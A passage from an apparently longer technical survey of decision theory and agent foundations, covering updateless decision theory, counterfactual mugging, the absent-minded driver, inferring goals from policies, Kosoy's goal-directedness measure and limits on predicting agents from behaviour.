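These theorems show that cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not that players will reach it. Two one-state controllers that always defect are also in equilibrium under any limit. The result also depends on players having no preference for fewer states within the limit. *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986) studies an infinitely repeated game in which each player wants the highest average payoff and, among controllers that achieve it, the one with the fewest states. It requires the choice of controller to remain optimal at every stage, and shows that constant cooperation then cannot be a solution. For example, while two grim triggers cooperate, neither uses its punishing state, so each player would rather drop it. But a player that has dropped it can't deter defection.

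In games of pure conflict, extra memory helps a player only if it has far more than its opponent. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. Neyman reports Ben-Porath's theorem that a player can eventually win every round if it has at least as many states as the opponent's number of states times the number of policies the opponent could be using. Against an opponent with two states, that is 2 × 26 = 52 states. The number of policies grows faster than exponentially with the opponent's memory, so the memory required soon becomes impractical. If the larger player's memory grows more slowly than exponentially with the smaller player's, the smaller player can keep the result close to even by choosing the longest random sequence of moves its memory can hold and repeating it.

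## Should an agent choose single actions or a whole map?

An agent with perfect recall in an ordinary environment can use backward induction to choose its actions one history at a time, and the resulting policy scores as well as any other. This can fail if the agent forgets what it did, or if something in the environment predicts what it would do. Decision theorists disagree about whether the agent should then choose the best action in its current situation, or choose the best overall policy and follow it.

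### Two copies of a program

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) on the forum LessWrong. Under UDT, a program responds to an input with the output that has the highest expected utility, calculated with the probabilities it had before the input arrived. A year later, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, Dai described a problem this method can get wrong.

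One copy of a program receives the input 1, and another copy receives 2. Each must output A or B without communicating, and they succeed only if their outputs differ. The program has four possible policies, or maps from inputs to outputs.

| Policy | Output on 1 | Output on 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | fail |
| **AB** | A | B | **succeed** |
| **BA** | B | A | **succeed** |
| BB | B | B | fail |

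Suppose the copy that receives 1 considers only its own output. Its chance of success depends on what it assumes about the other copy.

| Assumption about the other copy | Chance of success with A | Chance of success with B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to output A or B | ½ | ½ |
| Gives the same output | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the opposite output | 1 | 1 |

Every assumption leads to a tie, so the program needs a tie-breaking rule, such as taking the alphabetically first option. The other copy runs the same code, also finds a tie, and breaks it the same way, so both output A and fail.

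Dai's corrected version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy before it looks at the input. It finds that AB and BA are the best of the four policies and picks AB because it comes before BA alphabetically. Both copies do this calculation and choose AB. Each then looks up its own input in that policy, so the first outputs A and the second outputs B.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives formal definitions of the two versions. Let E be a possible course of events and U(E) its utility. On receiving input X, the original version chooses the output Y that maximises

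Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E)

where M(X, Y, E) is the probability of E if the program outputs Y on input X. UDT 1.1 chooses the map f that maximises

Σ M(f, E) U(E)

and then outputs f(X). Both sums run over all the possible courses of events.

McAllister's definition does not include a method for calculating M, so a designer could make the original version succeed by supplying an M that predicts success for A on input 1 and for B on input 2. But the designer would have to choose the policy AB before writing such an M.

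The problem can arise even without a tie for the best policy. Suppose AB earns two points, BA earns one, and the other policies earn nothing. If each copy expects the other to follow BA, neither can gain by changing its own output. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far*, the first post in a series on making UDT practical to compute, describes this as a game between versions of an agent in different situations. They share a goal but can still settle into an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than another.

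### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) concerns a being called Omega that predicts people accurately and never lies. Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands on tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands on heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. The coin has already landed on tails when Omega explains this arrangement and asks for the money.

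Only one entry in the agent's policy matters, the one for tails.

| Action after tails | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. Once the coin has landed on tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. Nesov stipulates that Omega will never make the offer again, so the agent can't pay in the hope of winning next time.

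Even an agent following the original version of UDT pays, because it still counts the possibility of heads. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* lists two theories under which an agent refuses: causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, and evidential decision theory, which considers whatever the action is evidence for. The dispute in this example is therefore about whether to ignore possibilities that an observation has ruled out, while the two-copies problem is about coordinating different entries in a policy.

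An agent that knew about the offer before the toss would want to commit to paying. Nesov suggests a contract under which it would lose $1,000 if it refused Omega's request, so that paying would be cheaper than refusing. In his example the agent has no chance to sign one, but it can still benefit if it is the kind of agent that pays. A commenter on his post argues that anyone who wants to be a person who does X in situation Y must actually do X when Y arises.

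*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* gives another reason to commit. An agent that can rewrite its own code and expects to meet predictors will replace a decision procedure that predictably does badly with them. Designers should therefore study procedures that such an agent would keep.

The case for paying looks stronger if Omega asks for $100 on both heads and tails, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays is certain to gain $9,900. An agent that treats its choice in the other case as fixed will refuse whichever way the coin lands, to save $100, and will gain nothing.

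The case against paying in Nesov's version is that the agent knows how the coin landed, so nothing it does now can bring it the $10,000. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, argues that an agent controls only its present choice, so it doesn't matter what would have happened if it had also chosen differently at other times. He compares this to a prisoner's dilemma in which both players defect. They would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone. By the same reasoning, the $4,950 figure shows that it was good to be an agent that pays, but not that paying is a good choice now.

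*Weird Random Newcomb Problem* separates two easily confused questions: what a program should output if its goal is money, and how a programmer should design it to earn money. One can agree that a programmer should write a program that pays Omega and still think an agent free to choose after the coin lands tails should refuse. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats paying as a way to cooperate with one's past self and keeps this separate from decision theory, though its practical advice is the same.

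Another commenter on Nesov's post gives a more familiar case. Two lottery tickets are left, and one wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys you one for $100, and it loses. Some readers thought you would owe Bob the $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Another replied that repaying Bob is also an investment in a long-term relationship, and you have no such relationship with Omega.

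### When the two methods agree

Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, cite a well-known result for agents with perfect recall. A policy is best in advance if and only if, at each point the agent actually reaches, it has no better plan for the rest of the problem. In their model, the environment responds only to actions the agent takes.

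To see why these conditions matter, let P(o) be the probability that the first observation is o, given the agent's first action. The expected score of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σ P(o) V_o(π)

where V_o(π) is the expected score after observing o. If both conditions hold, V_o(π) depends only on the first action and the entries for histories that begin with o. Changing what the agent does after tails can't affect its score after heads. The best entries after tails are therefore the same whether the probability of tails is one half, as it was in advance, or 1, as it is now. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

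In counterfactual mugging the agent has perfect recall, but the environment responds to an action that the agent would have taken. Let x be 1 if the agent pays after tails and 0 if it refuses. Then

V = ½ × 10,000x + ½ × (−100x)

The first term is the score after heads, but it depends on the map's entry for tails. An agent that updates on seeing tails drops this term from its calculation.

In the two-copies problem, the environment responds only to the actual outputs. But if we treat the copies as one agent that acts twice, that agent lacks perfect recall, because the second copy has no record of the first copy's output. The second copy could work out that output if it knew the policy, but it is still trying to choose the policy. Piccione and Rubinstein trace this way of describing a team to Isbell's 1957 work, in which a forgetful decision maker can be an organisation whose members have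 the same interests.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example is a driver planning a trip home from a bar. The first exit from the highway leads to a dangerous area, worth 0 points. The second leads home, worth 4, and the highway ends at a motel, worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at each one the driver can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

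With memory, the driver could continue past the first exit, take the second, and earn 4 points. Without it, he has the same information at both exits, so his policy has a single entry for both. He earns 0 if that entry is "exit" and 1 if it is "continue".

He can do better by making a random choice at each exit. If he continues with probability p, he reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p). His expected score is

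p² + 4p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p²

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give him 1.25. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers a version in which only getting home counts. The best probability is then one half, which gets him home a quarter of the time, while both deterministic policies always fail.

Under a deterministic policy, the driver has to take the same action at every exit, like the agent with one memory state in the previous section. If he makes a new random choice at each exit, he can act differently from one exit to the next. Piccione and Rubinstein credit Isbell with proving that random choices can improve on every deterministic policy only if the agent is absent-minded, meaning that it may be unable to tell an earlier point in a run from a later one.

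Kuhn's theorem, described in the first section, says that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy if and only if the agent has perfect recall. The driver example shows that without perfect recall, a behavioural strategy may also have no equivalent mixed strategy. A mixed strategy has the driver pick "always exit" or "always continue" at random before he leaves the bar, and neither gets him home. The behavioural strategy with p = 2/3 gets him home 2/9 of the time.

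In the two-copies problem, a mixed strategy can succeed every time while using AB and BA half the time each, which no behavioural strategy can do. A coin toss before the copies separate chooses the policy for both. If each copy makes its own random choice instead, they sometimes give the same output. Randomness isn't needed for success, since AB always succeeds on its own.

The driver's best policy can look wrong once he is on the road. Suppose he must choose a deterministic policy and plans to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Exiting now would earn him 2 points on average, while his plan earns 1.

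Allowing random choices doesn't remove this conflict. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit 2/3 as often as the first, so he believes there is a 60% chance that he is at the first. Suppose he can now choose a new probability p and will use it at any later exit too. He expects

0.6[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + 0.4[p + 4(1 − p)]

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he would abandon his plan. The only probability he would not want to change in this way is p = 4/9, which earns 32/27 points (about 1.19), less than the original plan earns.

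His reasoning is different if he can change only his present action and assumes he will follow the plan at the other exit. Exiting now earns 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points on average. If he continues from the first exit, he earns an average of (1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × 1 = 2 points, and if he continues from the second, he earns 1. Continuing therefore also earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 points on average, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

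Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best policy always passes this test. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they report that Aumann, Hart and Perry consider the test the only correct way to reason at an exit. Piccione and Rubinstein disagree, and ask why a driver should believe that changing his mind now tells him nothing about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

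Gilboa proposed treating the driver as two separate agents, each equally likely to act first. In one equilibrium, one agent always exits and the other always continues, which earns 2 points on average. The original driver can't follow this plan because he has no way to tell which agent he is. Dai's copies can follow different instructions because they receive different numbers.

### The cost of comparing every policy

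UDT 1.1 has to search a policy space that grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Backward induction avoids this search in an ordinary environment, but it doesn't work if the environment can respond to the whole policy. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* points out that for any policy there is an environment that rewards only that policy and punishes every other. No search method can do well in all of these environments without trying nearly every policy.

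The post rules out most such environments and looks for a good policy by making local improvements. This is closer to the original version of UDT, and it no longer guarantees coordination. In the two-copies problem with unequal prizes, it could get stuck at BA.

The problem is also hard for forgetful agents in ordinary environments. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that it is NP-complete to distinguish problems in which some policy reaches a target score from those in which every policy falls short by a fixed margin. A commercial program that guarantees the best policy when it finishes could solve only tiny examples.

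Tewolde and colleagues instead look for policies that the agent can't improve by changing its action once while keeping the rest of the policy fixed. They tested several methods on 61 problems. The fastest were versions of regret matching, which keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the agent's current mixture of actions, then chooses actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals. Regret matching was often orders of magnitude faster than the usual gradient methods, and its policies scored at least as well, though they were not necessarily optimal.

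### Probabilities fixed in advance

The value of $4,950 depends on the agent's probabilities before the toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 1/2 in that calculation come from, since the agent learns about the coin only after it has landed.

A commenter on Nesov's post makes a similar objection with a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 33%. Under UDT, the same threshold applies even after Omega has appeared, because the agent still counts the possibility of meeting No-mega instead.

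Other commenters replied that there might equally be a being who rewards people for paying Omega. If the two beings are equally likely and offer the same reward, they cancel out. The answer still depends on the probabilities the agent had before it met anyone. A UDT agent can respond to new evidence, since its policy can specify a different action for each history, but it chooses all those actions using its original probabilities. If these give too much weight to a predictor that doesn't exist, the agent may keep making sacrifices for it.

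*UDT1.01 The Story So Far* argues that the usual descriptions of UDT hide this problem by putting everything the agent needs to know into its initial probabilities. It suggests choosing a limited class of environments in which an agent can learn what kind of predictors it faces, then looking for a method that eventually does well in all of them. An agent using such a method would have to learn from experience which commitments were worth making.

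### What would follow from a different policy

To compare policies, an agent using UDT 1.1 has to know what would happen if its program had each one. But a deterministic program has only one policy, so supposing that it has another means supposing that a fixed calculation gives a different answer, much like supposing that 7 is even. Schwarz raises this difficulty for functional decision theory, a related proposal by Yudkowsky and Soares in which the agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this means reasoning from an impossible supposition, and Schwarz notes that they still need to say how to calculate the probabilities that follow from it.

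In a finite model, we can avoid the problem by defining the environment as a function of the policy and the observation history. *UDT1.01 The Story So Far* does this, so its environments specify what would happen under every policy. UDT 1.1 also removes the original version's uncertainty about how the program's output on input 1 is related to its output on input 2, because each map specifies both.

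This leaves open how an agent could work out such an environment for itself. If a predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's program, changing the agent's policy should presumably change the prediction. If the predictor runs a simplified version, or relies on how similar agents behaved in the past, it is unclear how much of the prediction should change. McAllister notes that Dai doesn't explain how the function M would handle such cases.

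## Can an agent's goal be read off its map?

A designer who knows the goal can score every policy and pick the best. An observer who knows only the policy must instead work out what goal, if any, the agent is pursuing. Economists infer preferences from choices in this way. Machine learning researchers infer reward functions from behaviour, which they call inverse reinforcement learning.

### Every policy maximises something

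Take any policy π. Call the complete record of actions and observations up to the horizon a run, and give each run a utility:

U_π(run) = 1 if every action in the run is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 in every run, whatever the environment does. No policy can get more than 1, so π maximises expected utility.

Policy 010 in the copying task, for example, always gives the opposite of the flip. For T = 2, a run is a first action, a flip and a second action, so eight runs are possible. The utility function for 010 assigns 1 to two of them: action 0, flip 0, action 1; and action 0, flip 1, action 0. Policy 010 always produces one of these runs. Policies 000 and 011 do so half the time, and the other five never do.

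Learning that an agent maximises some utility function is therefore uninformative. No behaviour could be evidence against this claim, and it doesn't help us predict anything. However long we have watched the agent, and whichever action it takes next, some utility function will fit that action and everything it has done so far.

One reply is to let utility depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. The table lists the optimal policies for an agent that prefers one outcome to another, under four definitions of an outcome.

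| What counts as the outcome | Optimal policies |
|---|---|
| Whether the second action matches the flip | 001 and 101 if it prefers a match, 010 and 110 if it prefers a mismatch |
| The second action | 000 and 100 if it prefers 0, 011 and 111 if it prefers 1 |
| The flip | All eight, whichever side it prefers |
| The whole run | Each of the eight, for some preference |

Under the first definition, an agent that always answers 0 can't be maximising utility unless it is indifferent between the outcomes. If we see the agent follow 001, we can infer that it prefers a match. Under the third definition we can't infer anything, because the agent has no influence over the coin. We can't work out from the policy which definition to use, so we have to choose the outcomes ourselves.

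Another reply is to penalise complicated utility functions. A program that computes U_π has to work out what π prescribes, so for most policies with T = 10 it needs about as many bits as the table, or roughly 1,000. A utility function that gives one point for each copied flip has a much shorter program. We could credit an agent with a goal only if the goal is much simpler than the agent's policy. This seems promising if the agent pursues its goal well, but people make systematic mistakes, and an observer has to separate the mistakes from the goals.

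### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner maps reward functions to policies and contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and how the environment works, so watching the person for longer would not help.

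Any reward function is compatible with any policy. Given a policy π, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π.

Suppose an agent in the copying task follows 001, and we know it is rewarded either for copying the flip or for reversing it. A planner gives one of eight policies for each reward, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 planners and 128 planner-reward pairs. Sixteen pairs are compatible with 001, eight for each reward, because the planner must give 001 for the agent's actual reward but can give any of the eight policies for the other. If all 128 pairs were equally likely beforehand, the two rewards are still equally likely once we know the entire policy.

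Inverse reinforcement learning has other ambiguities, but they are less serious. Doubling every reward changes neither the best policy nor the agent's preferences. Several reward functions may explain what a rational agent does in one environment, but watching it in enough other environments can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this need not work for an agent that may be irrational, because a planner can account for its behaviour in every environment.

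A machine that tries to help could do harm if it is wrong about the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward. For any policy the helper follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. Unless something rules out that reward function, the helper's regret could be that large.

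### Does simplicity favour the right split?

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

Any compatible pair gives us the policy if we apply the planner to the reward. This takes only a short extra program, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. In the other direction, short programs can turn π into each of these compatible pairs:

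| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | 0 for every action |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action π prescribes, 0 for any other |

All three pairs are therefore at most a few bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair. They describe a person as having no preferences, as perfectly rational, or as perfectly irrational. The reward in the middle row is a step-by-step version of U_π. None of the pairs would help identify what the person was trying to achieve.

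We can also reverse the goal in any compatible pair. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward and then applies p. Given −R, it produces p(R), which is π, so (−p, −R) is also compatible. Its program is only slightly longer than the one for (p, R), since it adds two sign reversals. For example, saying that somebody likes chocolate and chooses what they like explains the same behaviour as saying that they hate chocolate and choose what they hate, and the second explanation is almost as simple.

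These results hold for programming languages in which the operations involved take at most c bits, for some small c. The results show that the right pair cannot be much simpler than the misleading ones. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is considerably more complex, but don't prove this because they have no formal definition of the right pair.

They support the conjecture by arguing that the right pair has to specify which behaviour is a mistake and how large each mistake is. They cite a study by Ariely and colleagues in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. An account that treats this effect as a bias must include its size in each case, whereas the three pairs in the table need no information beyond the policy. People also disagree about what is rational, and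 sometimes change their minds when they hear an argument. Choosing between their judgements adds information that isn't in the policy.

Counting running time as well as program length doesn't solve the problem, because a planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy does. Restricting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because each of the three pairs has one trivial part. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but we could then build a new pair in which the person is indifferent in half of all situations and perfectly rational in the other half.

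### Objections to the simplicity argument

Critics have replied that human behaviour may come from a planner acting on goals. If so, the shortest program for π might contain the right p and R. The misleading pairs would then have to contain them too, along with some extra code, and a search through programs in order of length would find the right pair first. But the brain may have no single reward function, and the shortest program that reproduces its behaviour may have no part recognisable as a goal. Even if it did, the right pair might be only a few bits shorter than the misleading ones.

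Those few bits could still matter. If we weight each pair by 2^(−length), as Hibbard's agent weights its models of the environment, and (p, R) is ten bits shorter than (−p, −R), then it is 1,024 times as likely. But the difference in length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the reversed pair would be shorter.

A further objection is that the same argument would apply to physics. We can reverse two parts of a physical theory so that the changes cancel out, and get a slightly longer theory that makes the same predictions, yet nobody concludes that Occam's razor is useless in physics. However, a physicist who only wants predictions can use either theory, while somebody who wants to satisfy a person's preferences has to choose between R and −R, and the wrong choice would be disastrous.

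*Preferences as an instinctive stance*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, discusses this difference in purpose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes an intentional stance, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. The follow-up describes a preference stance, which we take towards people to find out what they want so that we can help them get it.

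Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as nearly rational. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about what somebody else wants. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. These opposite goals both explain her choice. Her behaviour in other games might settle the question, but only because we would interpret it using the same kind of assumptions. The code of a program that played like Alice might also settle it, if we could tell what its variables stood for.

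### How rare is the performance?

Suppose we already have a goal in mind and want to know how strongly a policy supports it. One measure is the share of all policies that do at least as well:

score = −log₂ (share of policies that perform at least as well as this one)

Each extra bit means half as many policies do at least as well. In the copying task with T = 2, two of the eight policies always succeed, so each scores 2 bits. Six policies succeed at least half the time, so one that succeeds exactly half the time scores about 0.4 bits. A policy that never succeeds scores 0.

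For longer horizons, let performance be the expected number of flips the agent copies. A perfect policy must have the right entry at every history except the empty one, so there are always exactly two perfect policies.

| T | Perfect policies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 2 of 128 | 6 bits |
| 5 | 2 of 2^31 | 30 bits |
| 10 | 2 of 2^1023 | 1,022 bits |

The score is sensitive to small mistakes. With T = 5, a policy that is wrong at one of the 16 longest histories loses only 1/16 of a point on average. There are 32 such policies, so 34 policies do at least this well, and the score falls from 30 bits to about 26.

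So far we have given every policy the same weight. We could instead give a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. By convention, no program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. A policy's weight is then the sum of the weights of all the programs that compute it.

Suppose each of the two perfect policies has a 10-bit program in some language. Their combined weight is at least 2/1,024, so their score is at most 9 bits for any horizon. Ten bits is unrealistically short, but the Python program for copying in the fourth section has 736 bits, so in a language like Python the score could not be much above 736. With equal weights, the score for T = 20 is more than a million bits.

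A random table is extremely unlikely to copy perfectly, but a random program is much more likely to, because copying follows a simple rule. Weighting by program length is better for judging whether an agent needed more than a simple rule to do so well. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so in practice we could only estimate these weights.

We cannot use either score to determine the agent's goal. If we compare goals by how rarely policies achieve them, policy 001 gets 2 bits for copying and 3 bits for U_001, the utility function built to fit it, because only policy 001 among the eight is perfect for U_001. The contrived goal therefore scores higher unless we also penalise its complexity.

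### How hard is the task?

The same comparison can measure the difficulty of a task. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proposes that an environment is easy if many simple policies get good results in it. He first considers two other measures, the complexity of the environment and the complexity of the best sequence of actions, but both can be high even when a simple policy solves the task. In the copying task, for example, random observations make the best sequence of actions complex.

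Hernández-Orallo therefore looks at policies. His simplest measure is the length of the shortest program that computes a policy that earns the highest reward. He proves that this length can't be much greater than the complexity of the environment plus that of the number of steps, because a program that contains a description of the environment can find a best policy by trying every policy. Such a program might take extremely long to run.

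This measure can make a task look harder than it is. In one of Hernández-Orallo's illustrations, the highest reward requires a policy of complexity 30, but a policy of complexity 14 does almost as well. He recommends looking at how rewards are distributed among the policies at each level of complexity, instead of only at the best policy.

He also asks how likely an agent is to find a good policy by sampling. Let w(π) be the probability of trying policy π, let N be the number of different policies tried, and let γ be a tolerance between 0 and 1. The search succeeds if at least one of the N policies has a reward of at least

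R_mean + (1 − γ)(R_max − R_mean)

where R_max and R_mean are the highest and average rewards over all policies. With γ = 0, only the highest reward is good enough. With γ = 1, an average one will do.

Suppose each policy is equally likely and γ = 0. In the copying task with T = 2, an agent succeeds 25% of the time with one try, 46% with two, and 79% with four. With T = 5, the agent would have to try about 629 million policies for an even chance of success. The agent would need far fewer tries if w favoured policies with short programs.

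### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a status report on a research programme that aims at a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, Vanessa Kosoy proposes a way to measure how goal-directed a policy is without knowing its goal. The measure combines performance with a penalty for complicated goals:

g(π) = sup over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

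The minimum is over every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π. The symbols have these meanings:

- U is a utility function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each infinite history of observations and actions. A program must be able to compute it to any required precision.
- M is a universal Turing machine. It defines the agent's initial beliefs, which give more weight to environments with shorter programs on M. The expected utility of π and π′ is an average over these environments.
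- K(π′) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the policy π′, and K(U, M) is that of the goal and the beliefs together. A separate, fixed machine defines both.
- "sup" stands for supremum, which is the largest value of the bracket over all U and M, or the limit it approaches if there is no largest value.

For a given goal and set of beliefs, the bracket is the length of the shortest program that does as well as π, minus the number of bits needed to state the goal and beliefs. If the program takes 10,000 bits and the goal and beliefs take 500, this interpretation of the policy scores 9,500. The measure g(π) is the highest score of any interpretation.

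The contrived goal U_π no longer ranks first. It takes about as many bits to describe as π does, and π is one of the policies that achieve it, so the bracket is at most about zero. If π is good at achieving U, the reversed goal also ranks low, because almost any simple policy would do at least as well as π at keeping U low, which makes the minimum small.

The measure can exclude these interpretations because it assumes that an agent's goal is something the agent achieves well, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If an agent wanted to copy the coin but always got it wrong, the measure would not count its attempts to copy.

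Kosoy notes that g(π) is never much greater than K(π), and suggests reading it as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. Copying a coin then involves hardly any agency, because the policy is about as simple as the goal. A random table should not score highly either, because most of the bits in its long description don't help it achieve any goal simpler than the table itself. Kosoy conjectures that a short program that generates policies from random bits will produce policies with low g on average.

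If a controller with n memory states can carry out a policy, then g for that policy is at most on the order of n log n, because that many bits can describe the controller. Kosoy leaves open how close such policies can come to this limit. She also defines a variant that replaces the shortest program with the rarity score above, weighted by program length, and asks whether it differs from g by more than a constant.

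A commenter on Kosoy's post objected that some powerful agents would score too low. A very slow brute-force search can have a short program, so its policy would have a low K(π), and therefore a low g, however well it achieved its goal. Kosoy agreed that this was important, and said she saw the measure as a toy model and that a realistic version would have to account for computing time.

### Goals that depend on finitely many steps

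Another commenter tried to find a tighter limit on controllers' scores, using a short program that tests every controller up to a certain size and imitates the one with the highest utility. If this worked, no controller of that size could score much higher than the program's length. The commenter saw that it would fail under Kosoy's definition, because a program can calculate each utility to any precision but can't always determine whether two utilities are equal. The commenter therefore suggested allowing only utility functions whose values a program can always compare.

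Kosoy replied that the program still couldn't measure performance, because the average over environments is uncomputable. She also thought the restriction was too strong. A program that compares two infinite histories has to stop after reading finitely many steps, so the utility could depend on only finitely many steps. That would exclude even ordinary discounting, in which every later reward has some weight. Each such utility function would also have an optimal policy with a finite description, which would limit how high g could be.

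The finite model has this restriction. With a horizon of T, every policy fits in a table of N log₂|A| bits, so g can exceed that figure by at most a constant. For T = 10 in the copying task, the limit is about 1,023 bits. The measure is infinite for AIXI, which maximises utility over an unlimited future and which no program can compute.

The commenter still thought it looked like a mistake that a program might be unable to tell whether an endless series of 0s and an endless series of 1s had the same utility. Kosoy disagreed, because a program can compare the two utilities within any margin of error. She added that exact comparisons would be possible for repeating histories if a finite-state machine defined the utility function.

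Even a high value of g might not identify a single goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is optimal for two utility functions under the same beliefs, each must be a rescaled version of the other near any given history. She later marked this as false. If the policy never takes a certain action, we can set the utility of everything that follows that action to zero, and the policy will still be optimal. So we can't infer from the agent's behaviour how it would value the results of actions it never takes.

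### Predicting an agent in a new situation

An observer may want to know an agent's goal mainly to predict its next action. A complete map would give that action, but an observer usually sees only part of the map. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study what an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in an environment where nobody has watched it.

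They assume much more about the agent than Armstrong and Mindermann do. The agent acts as if it has a causal model of the world, and it always takes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. It is also "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original environment. The observer knows those effects too, including the resulting utility. For this to be possible, the agent must have tried every decision, perhaps while exploring before it settled on a policy.

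These assumptions still don't determine what the agent will do elsewhere. In one of Bellot and colleagues' examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure, which is good in 40% of patients, also affects the outcome. The AI then has to treat patients who are all taking a second drug that gives them good blood pressure. The table shows how often each treatment succeeds in the original environment and how often it would succeed with the second drug according to two causal models.

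| Treatment | Original environment | With the second drug, model A | With the second drug, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit all the original data. They give different predictions for how patients whose blood pressure used to be poor would respond once the drug had improved it, which nobody has observed. An AI with model A would choose treatment 1, and one with model B would choose treatment 0.

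Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. Suppose that the new environment fixes some variable Z at the value z, that utility lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent sees nothing else before it decides. The observer can rule out a decision d* if and only if there is another decision d for which

P_d(z) E_d[Y | z] − ( P_d*(z) E_d*[Y | z] + 1 − P_d*(z) ) > 0

Here P_d(z) is the probability that Z already had the value z in the original environment when the agent took decision d, and E_d[Y | z] is the average utility in those cases. The first term is the lowest expected utility d could have in the new environment, since it assigns a utility of 0 to every unobserved case. The expression in brackets is the highest expected utility d* could have there, since it assigns a utility of 1 to the unobserved cases.

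For the medical AI, treatment 1 succeeded in every patient with good blood pressure, and treatment 0 succeeded in half of them. To rule out treatment 0, we would need 0.4 × 1 − (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) to be positive, but it is −0.4. The test for ruling out treatment 1 is also negative, at −0.8, so the AI might choose either treatment.

The result would be different if 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, with treatment 1 succeeding in 80% of those patients and treatment 0 in 20%. Treatment 1 would then succeed in at least 72% of all patients taking the second drug, and treatment 0 in at most 28%. Any AI that met the assumptions would choose treatment 1. The more common the new conditions were in the original environment, the easier it is to predict the agent.

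Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision. They also show that behaviour alone can't establish whether an agent believes its decisions are fair or harmful, because such beliefs depend on what it thinks would have happened if it had decided differently.

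## Does good performance reveal what is inside?

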